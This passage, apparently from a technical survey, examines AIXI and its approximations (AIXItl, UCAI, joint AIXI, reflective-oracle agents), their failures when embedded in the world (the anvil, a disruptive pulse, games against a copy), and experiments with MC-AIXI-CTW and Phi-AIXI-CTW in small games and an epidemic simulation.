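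In some programming languages the second version could be shorter. If it were three bits shorter, it would have eight times the weight, and AIXItl could press 0. Even a thousand rounds would teach the agent nothing about exceptions, because each time it sees $s$, the past round becomes an ordinary one and the new round becomes the exception. For AIXI this hardly matters, because hypotheses in which the current $h$ is a real hash outweigh the others by a factor of about $2^{256}$.

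One reader objected that how $h$ relates to $s$ has no bearing on how the button relates to the money, so an agent that failed here would also fail if both strings were noise. The reply was that being unable to prove that $h$ is a hash affects AIXItl in the same way as a reliable sign that it isn't. The reply is right that noise is different, because with pure noise every round is alike and no exception arises.

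Even so, the game does not defeat Hutter's algorithm in general. In an ordinary language, a rule that reverses the payment in one round should take extra bits, and AIXItl would then press 1. More importantly, the agent does not need a single program that can reverse the hash. For each possible $s$ there is a policy program that stores $s$, computes its hash and compares the result with $h$. If they match, the program presses 1 and claims the value that follows from the hash hypothesis; otherwise it claims 0. A single argument shows that all these programs are valid, whichever strings turn up later.

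If $l$ is large enough for 256 bits plus the rest of the program, and $l_P$ is large enough for the proof, each $h$ that the game can produce has a candidate that matches it. That candidate's claim is far higher than the claim of any candidate that treats the round as an exception, so AIXItl presses 1. It does this by brute force, running more than $10^{77}$ programs for each press. The essay's argument therefore holds only if $l$ is smaller and the language is unlucky.

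The simpler agent with a time-limited mixture of probabilistic environments should also learn the game. One hypothesis is that the environment draws $s$ at random and prints its hash. Computing the probability of $h$ under this hypothesis before $s$ appears requires determining whether $h$ has a matching $s$, which takes longer than any practical $t$. The mixture therefore excludes this hypothesis and keeps those that treat both strings as noise in every round. Under these hypotheses no round is exceptional, so each payment is evidence that button 1 pays.

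A time-limited agent that considers only deterministic environment programs would also fail, but for a different reason. Its programs must store every random bit they reproduce. With $l = 1{,}000$, a program has room for the strings of three rounds, so after the fourth round almost certainly no program fits the history. Ordinary coin flips would eventually have the same effect.

### Katayama's computable variants

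In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) set out to remove restrictions including the fixed limit on program length. He identified three obstacles to computing AIXI. Environment programs can run forever, there are infinitely many of them, and the agent must compare real numbers with infinitely many digits. He says AIXItl handles the first obstacle with a time limit and the second with a length limit, but does not address the third. That description fits the time-limited mixture better than the proof-based algorithm, in which $l$ and $t$ restrict the policies and the mixture remains complete.

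Katayama's agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), writes its hypotheses in a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus. It therefore needs no time limit, and it sets no limit on program length either. Although the sum over programs is infinite, the agent can compute it one digit at a time, because the programs it has not yet examined have a limited total weight.

Suppose the programs examined so far contribute 0.50 to the value of action A and 0.30 to the value of action B, and the rest could add at most 0.10 to either. B's value is then at most 0.40, so the agent can stop and take A. This method can fail for AIXI because some of its programs will never print another percept, and the agent cannot tell which ones. The total weight of the programs it is uncertain about may therefore never fall below the gap between the two actions' values.

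Katayama proved that UCAI's action values are computable to any precision. But if two actions have equal values, comparing them digit by digit never ends. He therefore changes each program's weight by a random amount, at most about $2^{-64}$ of that weight, and proves that the agent then reaches a decision with probability one.

This does not contradict Leike and Hutter's theorem, because UCAI has a smaller class of hypotheses. By their argument, that class cannot contain an environment that predicts UCAI's actions and rewards it only for departing from the prediction. Katayama considers the class large enough for the real world, because an environment need not complete an unlimited computation within a single step. UCAI does improve on a time-limited mixture, because a terminating language can imitate any fixed time limit, and an agent with no length limit never runs out of hypotheses in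 a noisy world.

*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) accepts that UCAI may be stronger than AIXItl but finds that it has the same problem with computation time. Katayama argues that UCAI would still do better under a deadline, because it skips longer programs whenever shorter ones determine the choice. But a program contributes nothing unless it reproduces the whole history. If the history contains 100 coin flips, the chance that some program shorter than 80 bits reproduces them is about one in a million. UCAI would almost certainly have to work through some $10^{24}$ programs before finding one that did. If the deadline came sooner, all its actions would still score zero, and Katayama's rule is then to choose among them at random.

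## What happens when the agent is part of the world

In AIXI's definition, the environment affects the agent only by writing percepts on a tape. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but can't be hurt by anything in the game. A computer running an approximation of AIXI would be more like a character in the game, because objects around it could damage the circuits that choose its actions.

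The survey *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this position is harder. An embedded agent's world is not a function that takes the agent's action as input. The agent's models must fit inside the world they describe, and the agent must reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can be modified or can work against each other.

*Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018) emphasises that AIXI defines rational behaviour only for an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. No machine is bigger than the world it is part of. A smaller machine can still predict well by using a probabilistic model that treats whatever it can't compute as random, as weather forecasts do. But AIXI's guarantees don't cover such a machine, because they assume that the mixture includes the true environment.

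### The anvil

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example, AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to test a hypothesis that this brings reward. AIXI's equation maximises over all later actions, which assumes that AIXI will still remember the whole history and choose the best action after dropping the anvil. The programs in the mixture cannot contradict this assumption because they only produce percepts.

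The assumption alone does not make AIXI drop the anvil. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step. It assigns probability $u$ to the hypothesis that dropping the anvil raises its reward to 1 for good, and $d$ to the hypothesis that this lowers its reward to 0 for good. Otherwise, dropping the anvil costs it one step's reward and changes nothing else. With $m$ steps left, AIXI drops the anvil if

$$(u-d)\,m > 1-u-d$$

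If $u$ is 0.002 and $d$ is 0.001, it does so with 998 or more steps left. If $d$ is at least as large as $u$, it never does. AIXI doesn't need to understand that the anvil would destroy it, since a program that prints zeros after the impact has the same effect on its choice.

*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a defender, argues that such programs will have too little weight. The defender points out that after the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor would expect 2 and then perhaps zeros forever. The critic replies that an agent at the edge of a cliff will have no such countdown in its memory. Every run of zeros and every punishment it has experienced has ended, so the simplest program that fits its experience will probably predict that things will go on as before.

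A participant in an online debate suggested how AIXI could still learn about its body. A program that predicts camera images by simulating the room must specify where in the simulation to read the percepts, for example at the wires entering the agent's computer. If a simulated anvil crushes those wires, the signal stops, and the program would need extra code to predict further rewards. The program can also predict that actions have no effect once the motors are broken. AIXI would then avoid the anvil, although it would still be wrong about its own computation.

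Cole Wyeth has made a similar defence. He thinks nobody has argued for the anvil problem very rigorously, and that the lack of a guarantee that AIXI will protect itself doesn't prove that it will destroy itself. An approximation of AIXI might form accurate beliefs about its hardware, conclude that the hardware helps increase its reward, and protect the hardware for that reason.

Early guidance could help AIXI reach such beliefs in time. The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* would reduce the reward as AIXI lifts the anvil, and would hold a magnet to one of its fuses to show how this slows its arm. The critic has three objections:

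- AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly, so it might ignore a danger that it expected them to overlook.
- Small punishments would not rule out a huge reward at the bottom of the cliff.
- AIXI would notice that punishments come only when a person's hand is near the button, and might test what happens without the person.

The critic adds that training is hardest where the agent must work close to a danger, as a robot rescuing mountain climbers would. These objections are serious, but they apply to training by reward in general, since even a robot that understood perfectly that it had a body could learn the wrong lesson from punishments. Guidance therefore makes AIXI more likely to avoid the anvil but doesn't guarantee it. The lesson also might not last, because the longer AIXI survives, the less dangerous it estimates its actions to be.

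### Damage to the choice itself

The harder case is damage that changes which actions the machine chooses. Yudkowsky gives the example of drugs, which he says AIXI cannot understand even in theory.

Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.8 and another gives nothing. A magnetic pulse gives an immediate reward of 1, but makes the machine choose between the levers at random for the next ten steps. With 11 steps left, AIXI values accepting the pulse at 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9.0, because it assumes it will keep choosing the better lever. Refusing is worth 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so AIXI accepts, and collects about 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5.0.

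AIXI doesn't learn from this. The history now contains ten erratic lever pulls, each followed by exactly the reward that AIXI would have predicted for that lever. AIXI doesn't treat its own actions as evidence, so it doesn't infer from the erratic pulls that pulses cause bad choices. If someone offers another pulse, AIXI makes the same calculation and accepts again.

The result depends on which actions go into the history. If the history records the action that AIXI's formula would have chosen, the pulse looks like a change in the environment, after which the good lever gives a reward of only 0.4 on average for ten steps. AIXI can learn this and will then value the pulse at 5.0 and refuse it. This requires something to keep computing the correct action while the machine is disturbed. Wyeth has also proposed an "off-policy" definition of AIXI for histories that it did not choose. He expects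 this version to handle such interference reasonably.

### A game against a copy

In 2003 Yudkowsky claimed on a mailing list that a human can solve a fair and physically possible challenge that AIXItl cannot, even if the human has the same limits on size and speed. The challenge is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The numbers below are illustrative rewards for the agent in the left column.

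| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

In its simplest form, the game has three steps:

1. Someone makes an exact copy of the agent and puts the original and the copy in identical rooms.
2. Both learn the rules and the fact that the other player is a copy.
3. Each chooses once, without communicating.

A human can reason that the copy, being the same mind in the same situation, will make the same choice, so each will get 0.6 by cooperating or 0.2 by defecting. AIXItl evaluates its action as an input to the environment, which includes the copy. If it models the copy's choice as independent of that input, defecting always looks better, because it gives 1 instead of 0.6 if the copy cooperates and 0.2 instead of 0 if the copy defects. Both copies of AIXItl reason this way, so both defect and each gets 0.2.

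*The Problem with AIXI* attributes the failure to the fact that neither AIXI nor AIXItl is in its own hypothesis space. This is true of the version of AIXItl with a time-limited mixture, but Hutter's proof-based algorithm keeps the complete mixture. Because AIXItl is computable, that mixture includes worlds that contain a copy of it, but the programs that determine its actions don't have time to run the copy. Even a perfect simulation would not lead to cooperation, because the copy's predicted action would be the same whichever action the agent took.

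The argument assumes that cooperating is the right choice. In *Status of Superrationality*, Yudkowsky (2003) recommended choosing as if one's decision determined the output of the decision procedure wherever it runs, instead of the behaviour of one body. This conflicts with causal decision theory, and with the classical game theory built on it, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Under those theories, AIXItl plays correctly and the human makes a mistake, which benefits the human provided that the other player makes it too.

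The argument also requires that AIXItl have no good reason to expect its opponent to mirror it. An environment in which the other player copies the agent's move is computable, because a percept may depend on the latest action. AIXI would cooperate in a single game if it gave this environment a high enough probability. The threshold lies between one third and one half, depending on how often AIXI expects an independent opponent to cooperate.

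If the game is repeated and the copies stay synchronised, AIXI can learn to cooperate. Suppose both start by defecting, so the mirror hypothesis and the hypothesis that the opponent always defects fit the history equally well. If the mirror hypothesis is 10 bits longer, trying cooperation once is worthwhile if more than 512 rounds remain. Both copies try it in the same round, receive 0.6 each and keep cooperating, without either ever recognising that it is playing against itself.

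### A game that requires new code

In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, described a game that AIXItl would lose even after unlimited practice. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth \$1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth \$100. They are in neighbouring squares, and after five steps Rob's score is the value of everything held by robots in Rob's home square. Rob wins the full amount as follows:

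1. Rob moves to Omega's square.
2. Rob arranges the first eight registers of its computer so that they contain a simple program that will drop the cargo and then wait. Omega inspects these registers.
3. Rob drops its cargo, and Omega drops the \$100.
4. Rob picks up the \$100.
5. Rob returns home.

Omega reads the registers because simulating a huge AIXItl would take too much computation, and it accepts only code that makes the commitment obvious. A short program written for this game wins, but AIXItl can't win when it runs on Rob's computer, however large that computer is. AIXItl writes its actions to a single output register, so it can't change its own code, which is in the registers Omega inspects.

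This depends on how the builder connects AIXItl to the robot. One reader proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine and treating its output as a complete new program for Rob. The machine would save a backup, run the new program and then reload AIXItl. AIXItl could then rewrite its registers, but it would have no control over the backup and still wouldn't understand that it could die. Soares, who had anticipated connecting AIXItl's output to its code, replied that the theorems about AIXItl assume that it continues to run, so they don't apply to a machine that can replace it.

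Another reader objected that people can't rewrite their brains either, but Soares did not think this excused an ideal agent. He also described a more realistic game, in which Rob can cooperate or use an exploit that takes a long computation to find. Both players get 2 if they cooperate, and the exploit would give Rob 3 and Omega nothing. Omega can make sure that both get 1, and does so whenever Rob's computer heats up. A sensible agent would avoid the computation and get 2. AIXItl can't stop running its many programs, so its computer heats up and it gets 1.

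The precommitment game reveals less about AIXI's reasoning than the copy game does. AIXItl loses because its output channel can't produce the winning move, and the same equation would do better with a different output channel. The game still shows that Hutter's theorem can't mean AIXItl outperforms every program of bounded size and speed when they all run inside the world. The theorem compares programs by their own estimates of the reward they can earn through their outputs, so it doesn't cover rewards for the form of the code or for keeping the processor cool.

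### Treating the agent's actions as evidence

An obvious way to embed AIXI is to treat actions like percepts and predict both with a single universal distribution. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They say that people had usually assumed this approach would fail, but that nobody appears to have analysed it in detail.

Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ is now a distribution over complete histories, including what the agent does. After a history and a new action, its weight is

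$$w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=w_i\,\frac{\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

where $\xi_U$ is the universal mixture of these distributions. Unlike in AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's own action well.

This can change the result of the copy game. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.4 to both players cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.2 to both flipping coins. If it cooperates, the probability that the copy cooperates too is 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.54. If it defects, that probability is 0.1 and defecting is worth only 0.28, so the agent cooperates. An agent that ignored the connection would give the copy's cooperation a probability of 0.5 in both cases, value cooperating at 0.30 and defecting at 0.60, and defect. Choosing the action that would be the best news about the world is called evidential decision theory.

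However, joint AIXI can fail to learn very simple things. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that just returns the agent's latest action as the percept. AIXI's mixture learns this whatever the agent does. But there is an infinite sequence of actions for which the joint mixture never becomes reliably confident and repeatedly gives the correct percept a probability well below 1. The proof adapts an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on predicting some bits of a sequence when an adversary chooses the others.

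Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, as Solomonoff did, removes this failure. With the rescaled distribution, the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, as long as the percepts keep coming. The failure must therefore have come from missing probability. Suppose the joint mixture gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, with 0.399 missing. The agent then expects the history to end much more than it expects a wrong percept. Rescaling raises the probability of the correct percept to 0.998.

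Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but this is an open problem. The result also doesn't establish that learning is fast, though it is for AIXI's mixture.

The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, because joint AIXI's actions don't come from its own belief distribution and almost nothing is guaranteed about them. The bad sequences are uncomputable, and joint AIXI may never produce one. Nobody has proved whether it behaves well or badly in reasonable environments. The theorems concern only prediction, so they don't show that any version of AIXI would drop an anvil on itself.

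Joint AIXI also remains overconfident about its later choices. It learns from its past actions, but it still plans by taking a maximum over future ones, which is what makes AIXI a planner. In the earlier example, it could learn that pulses lead to erratic lever pulls and still accept the next pulse, because it wrongly assumes that it will choose the better lever afterwards.

### Reflective oracles

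Joint AIXI's actions look adversarial because AIXI is harder to compute than the environments in its mixture. The same mismatch arises when two AIXI agents interact, because each is uncomputable and therefore missing from the other's hypotheses. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Bayesian players learn to predict each other if their beliefs give some weight to the others' actual strategies, but the best response to those beliefs may not be among the strategies they consider.

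Adding stronger programs to the mixture doesn't help by itself. If the mixture includes programs with an oracle for the halting problem, the agent that plans with this mixture needs an even stronger oracle. In 2015, researchers at MIRI found a way to stop this regress. Their reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $q$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly $q$, the oracle may answer at random.

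The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

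A version of AIXI with this oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can contain other agents of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that there is no longer any reason to treat the agent's own actions as adversarial. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that one such oracle is limit computable, so a program with access to random bits can approximate the agent. No one has proved as good a result for ordinary AIXI.

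In *Limit-computable grains of truth for arbitrary computable extensive-form (un)known games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the approach to any computable game, including games whose rules the players don't know. They also proved that reflective oracles can provide the beliefs Self-AIXI needs, under which at least one of its candidate policies is optimal.

These results give an agent consistent beliefs about other agents that have beliefs about it, but they assume it has unlimited computation instead of a body with limited resources. Wyeth and Hutter regard this assumption as the approach's serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. A faster processor, for example, is of no use to an agent that can already compute everything it needs.

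### Predicting oneself along with others

Meulemans and colleagues at Google combined joint prediction with reflective oracles in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that describes the agent together with its surroundings, including how other agents learn. At every step the agent predicts both the next percept and its own next action, and it has to learn what kind of agent it is the same way it learns about everything else.

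Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but its starting weights treat the agent and the environment as independent. A description of the whole universe can use the same code for both. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, the rest of the world takes 500, and an instruction to run the agent twice takes 20. A universe with two copies of the agent then takes 1,520 bits, while one with the agent and a specific different agent of the same length takes 2,500. The first starts with $2^{980}$ times the weight of the second.

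But there could be up to $2^{1000}$ such different agents, and together they could outweigh the copy by about a million to one. The agent would then need about 20 matching choices between two options before it considered a copy about as likely as a different agent. Meulemans and colleagues proved more generally that, under a universal prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. Agents can also be similar without one being a copy of the other. Two AI systems may share a base model, or two agents may independently arrive at the same solution to a task.

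This gives the agent a reason to cooperate with its copy, because its own choice is evidence about the other's. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium as the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium for players who take their true similarities into account. They prove a weaker result for learning agents, which approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if their hypotheses include the true universe. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs.

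Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. If both copies initially expect the other to respond to cooperation with defection, they may defect forever without testing that expectation, just as AIXI keeps pulling a lever it believes is good enough. The agent also needs to give every action some probability, because an action with probability zero provides no evidence. A universal distribution does this.

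Self-prediction can also correct the mistake about the magnetic pulse. Once the agent has learned that its choices become random after a pulse, it can value the pulse using the actions it predicts it will take. That value is 5.0, so it refuses. If it instead takes a maximum over later actions, as AIXI does, the value is still 9.0 and it accepts. Meulemans and colleagues allow their agents to choose actions either by optimal planning or by distilling a policy from predictions, so including the agent in its own model does not by itself determine whether it accepts the pulse. A pulse that stopped the machine permanently would be harder to handle, because the agent could not learn from having experienced one.

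The universal version of their agent also relies on a reflective oracle, so it could not run inside a computable universe that it describes. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, avoided this by defining intelligence for agents that the environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and space. In their most extreme model, the agent is a collection of bits on the environment's tape, so an anvil, a pulse or a rewritten register is an ordinary change to those bits and needs no special treatment. But MIRI points out that the definition still relies on a superintelligent designer who considers the world from outside and selects the agent to put into it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

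## Approximations that have been run

The programs in this section avoid the problem of embeddedness because each plays a game that cannot affect its code. AIXI's mixture is uncomputable and a full expectimax search takes far too long, so they average over a smaller set of hypotheses, chosen to make the sum quick to compute, and sample some of the possible futures instead of examining them all.

Veness and colleagues published the first practical program of this kind, MC-AIXI-CTW, in 2011. "MC" stands for Monte Carlo (random sampling), and "CTW" for context tree weighting, a prediction method from the 1990s. Researchers later compared Self-AIXI and AIQI with this search program.

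### Averaging over context trees

MC-AIXI-CTW represents the history as a string of bits and predicts each percept one bit at a time. Each of its hypotheses is a tree. The most recent bits, taken in reverse order, determine a path from the root to a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is 1. In one small tree, this probability is 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, and 0.5 if both were 0.

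The leaves learn these probabilities by counting. A leaf that has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones gives the next 1 a probability of

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

so after three ones and no zeros it predicts another 1 with probability 0.875.

The program averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$ because the right tree is unknown. A tree whose description takes $c$ bits has a starting weight of $2^{-c}$. The description uses one bit for each branching point and one for each leaf above the maximum depth. With $D = 3$, the small tree above takes five bits and has a weight of 1/32, while a tree that ignores the past takes one bit and has a weight of 1/2.

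There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and each further level roughly squares the number. Context tree weighting computes the exact average without listing them. Every node $n$ stands for a context, such as "the last bit was 0", and counts the bits that have followed it. From these counts it computes

$$P_n = \tfrac12\,K_n + \tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

where $K_n$ is the probability that the node's own counting rule gave to those bits, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the same averages for the two contexts that are one bit longer. The first half covers trees that stop at this node, and the second covers trees that branch further. At the maximum depth, $P_n$ is just $K_n$. The value at the root is the mixture's probability for the whole string. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the tree, which is six nodes when $D$ is five.

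Suppose $D$ is 1 and the string is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with the first bit used only as context. A tree that doesn't use the previous bit assigns the other four bits a probability of 3/128. A tree that predicts from the previous bit assigns them 9/64, six times as much, because 0 was always followed by 1 and 1 by 0. Both trees started with equal weight, so the odds are now six to one in favor of the second, and the mixture assigns a probability of 0.79 to the next bit being 1.

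Like AIXI, the program treats actions as part of the context but does not predict them or learn from them as evidence. It also keeps exact Bayesian averaging and a preference for simplicity, but it measures simplicity by the size of a tree instead of the length of a program. This limits the patterns it can learn. In one of the games below, each step takes four bits and the trees use the previous 96 bits, or about 24 steps. If a reward arrived at every 30th step, a very short program could describe the pattern, but the trees could learn only that, after 24 steps without reward, the next step has about a one in six chance of bringing one.

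### Sampling the future

To choose an action, MC-AIXI-CTW builds a search tree of possible futures. It repeats the following steps, usually several hundred times or more:

1. Start from the present history. Choose actions by the rule below and draw percepts at random from the mixture, updating the mixture along the way.
2. On reaching a history that is not yet in the search tree, add it.
3. Take random actions from there until the horizon.
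4. Include the total reward in the running average for every history and action along the path, then restore the mixture to its present state.

The rule in the first step favours actions that have done well so far, but also gives a bonus to those the search has seldom tried:

$$\arg\max_a\left\{\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}\right\}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward found after action $a$. Dividing by the remaining horizon $m$ and the range of possible rewards, $\beta-\alpha$, puts it on a common scale. $T$ counts visits, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the search has tried one action 90 times with a scaled average of 0.6, and another 10 times with 0.5. With $C = \sqrt2$, the totals are 0.92 and 1.46, so the search tries the second action next.

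The estimates converge to the expectimax values as the number of samples grows without limit, but with few samples they still include many random later actions, where AIXI would assume the best ones. In the cheese maze, a game with four actions and 16 observations, the program sampled 500 sequences of actions and observations, while a full search over the eight-step horizon would cover about $2.8\times10^{14}$.

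The experiments used horizons of two to 12 steps, which are too short for most exploration to appear worthwhile. In the earlier two-lever example, an agent with 12 pulls left would try the risky lever only if the favourable hypothesis was at most three bits longer than the other. Veness and colleagues therefore departed from AIXI by making the program take random actions while it learned, with a probability that fell over time.

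### Results in nine games

After the learning phase, Veness and colleagues turned off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. The table gives the resources the program needed to play eight small games optimally or nearly optimally. The last column gives the score when they replaced the search tree with a simpler planner that tries each first action and then continues at random. The simpler planner used the same amount of experience and the same number of samples.

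| Game | Steps of experience | Samples per action | Seconds per action | Score with search tree | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
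| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The search tree made a large difference in only one game. In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger, and opening it loses 100 points. The other hides gold worth 10. Listening loses one point and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening the indicated door is worth −6.5 points on average after one report and 6.7 after two that agree. An agent that only compares immediate rewards will therefore listen until it is confident and then open a door, as a good planner would.

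Extended tiger adds a chair. The agent must stand up before it can open a door, but can hear the tiger only while seated. The gold is now worth 30. Even after the agent has located the tiger, if it stands up and then picks one of its four actions at random, it is as likely to lose 100 as to gain 30, so the simpler planner rates standing up as a bad move. Its score of −0.97 is close to the −1 per step an agent would get by listening forever. Tree search finds the good continuation and then samples the bad one less often.

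Veness and colleagues also compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier learning programs. U-Tree sorts histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test shows that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ predicts with a method derived from data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in every small game the two could run on. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not handle the 19,683 possible observations in noughts and crosses. U-Tree did well in most games, but its tests took so long that it could not use as much experience as MC-AIXI-CTW.

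The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the player sees only nearby walls and whatever is in its line of sight, and smells food a few squares away. The best possible score is unknown. The program improved with experience and with more samples, and it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, as one would expect with a horizon of four steps. Veness and colleagues also noted that it had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, although the rewards they list include nothing for catching one.

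### Whose failure is it?

A good score in such a game is weak evidence about AIXI, because the programmers chose hypotheses that suit the game, while AIXI's universal prior covers every computable environment and may be dogmatic. A bad score is also hard to interpret, because the program may lack the right hypothesis or search too little, and neither is a flaw in AIXI.

Performance on Tiger can depend heavily on the amount of search. When Catt and colleagues ran the same design with 500 samples per action and 10,000 steps of experience, it averaged −0.29, compared with 1.12 in the table. Part of the gap may come from having less experience. But Veness and colleagues varied the number of samples with the learned model fixed and found that Tiger and its extended version needed more search than most of the other games.

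*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared AIXI with several exploring agents using the open-source software AIXIjs. The agents moved around a 10×10 maze, losing one point for each step and 10 for hitting a wall. A dispenser on one tile gave 100 points with a probability of 0.75 at each step. The agents could see only whether the neighbouring tiles were walls. They planned six steps ahead with 600 samples, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

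These experiments keep the Bayesian averaging and the sampled search, but all hypotheses start with equal weight, so the AIXI agent doesn't favor simpler ones. In the first set of hypotheses, only the dispenser's location varies. In the second, the agent is uncertain about every tile separately. The agent explored more of the maze and earned significantly more reward with the second set. With the first, it became certain as soon as it found a dispenser and stayed there. With either set, it had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150.

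In a larger maze, the AIXI agent settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one. This looks like the "good enough effect" that Orseau proved for AIXI, but the agent's six-step lookahead could produce the same behaviour. The agent discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so those six steps covered only about 6 per cent of the total weight it gave to future rewards. A better dispenser 20 steps away could not affect its plan.

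In one clear departure from the ideal, the AIXI agent did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it did so three times in four, although a reliable dispenser is easier to identify. Aslanides and colleagues trace this to the planner. With a reliable dispenser, one visit without a reward eliminates a tile. The agent soon rules out every tile within six steps, and then all its sampled futures look equally bad. With an unreliable dispenser, a tile keeps a quarter of its relative weight after one failed visit, so the agent still has some reason to move around. Real AIXI with a long horizon would plan beyond the eliminated tiles and walk to the unexplored ones.

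Thompson sampling, which is asymptotically optimal in mean, earned less reward than AIXI here. It picked one possible location at a time, walked there and waited for the rest of its six steps, or did nothing useful if the location was too far away. The gap narrowed when each agent had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, because planning with a single hypothesis takes less computation. These results do not contradict the optimality theorem, which guarantees good behaviour only in the long run.

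An agent that sought only information explored thoroughly. In one run it found the dispenser early but ignored it, and it had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

### Questions instead of recent bits

Context trees can use only the last few steps of the history. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces the recent bits with answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the number of steps so far is a multiple of seven. The program, Φ-AIXI-CTW, then uses context tree weighting to average over trees that use this short summary.

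A person has to supply the questions, written in a formal logic. The program tests random groups of them and discards most, keeping the questions that help to identify situations in which a particular reward is unusually likely. Different histories can have the same summary, so situations repeat, and the program can reuse its search results for as long as it runs. AIXI cannot do this because it treats every history as new.

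The first tests used four small problems: biased rock-paper-scissors, a taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger, a bank guard who must predict robberies from a suspect's visits, and a betting game called Jackpot. In Jackpot, a bet usually wins if the step number is a multiple of a number on a hidden list, and usually loses otherwise. The observations contain no information, but questions about divisibility make the pattern easy to learn. Φ-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as U-Tree and another program that groups histories into states. Both of those programs failed at Jackpot and the taxi problem, although they had the same questions available.

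The main test was an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, taken from email records. At each step, the agent saw incomplete and unreliable test results and chose one of 11 actions: do nothing, quarantine some of the best-connected people, or vaccinate a fifth of the population. The agent lost points for positive tests, quarantine and vaccination, and earned two points per person for ending the epidemic. The program kept between 23 and 34 of the 1,489 questions.

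The agent's behaviour changed sensibly with the penalty for infections and the strength of the vaccine. When the penalty was high and the vaccine was weak, it quarantined people almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. With a stronger vaccine, it mostly vaccinated. When the penalty was lower and the vaccine was strong, it did nothing most of the time. With a standard method of selecting questions, the agent did not improve in either of the two settings tested, which means that much of its success depended on how the questions were selected.

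The program also kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. Each such action lost it about 113 points. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that none of the available questions captured how a dose's effect depends on past vaccinations. More experience or deeper search would not have helped, because the program could not represent this dependence. AIXI's mixture, by contrast, includes short programs that count doses.

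A fixed set of hypotheses is therefore a permanent source of error. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) try to remove it in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* by letting a person add new models while the agent is running. A new model starts as if it had predicted past rewards exactly as well as the existing mixture, then gains or loses weight according to its own predictions. In epidemic tests, the agent adapted quickly when better models were added.

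The gain in hypotheses has a price in planning. Each model $i$ has its own policy $\pi_i$, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted vote:

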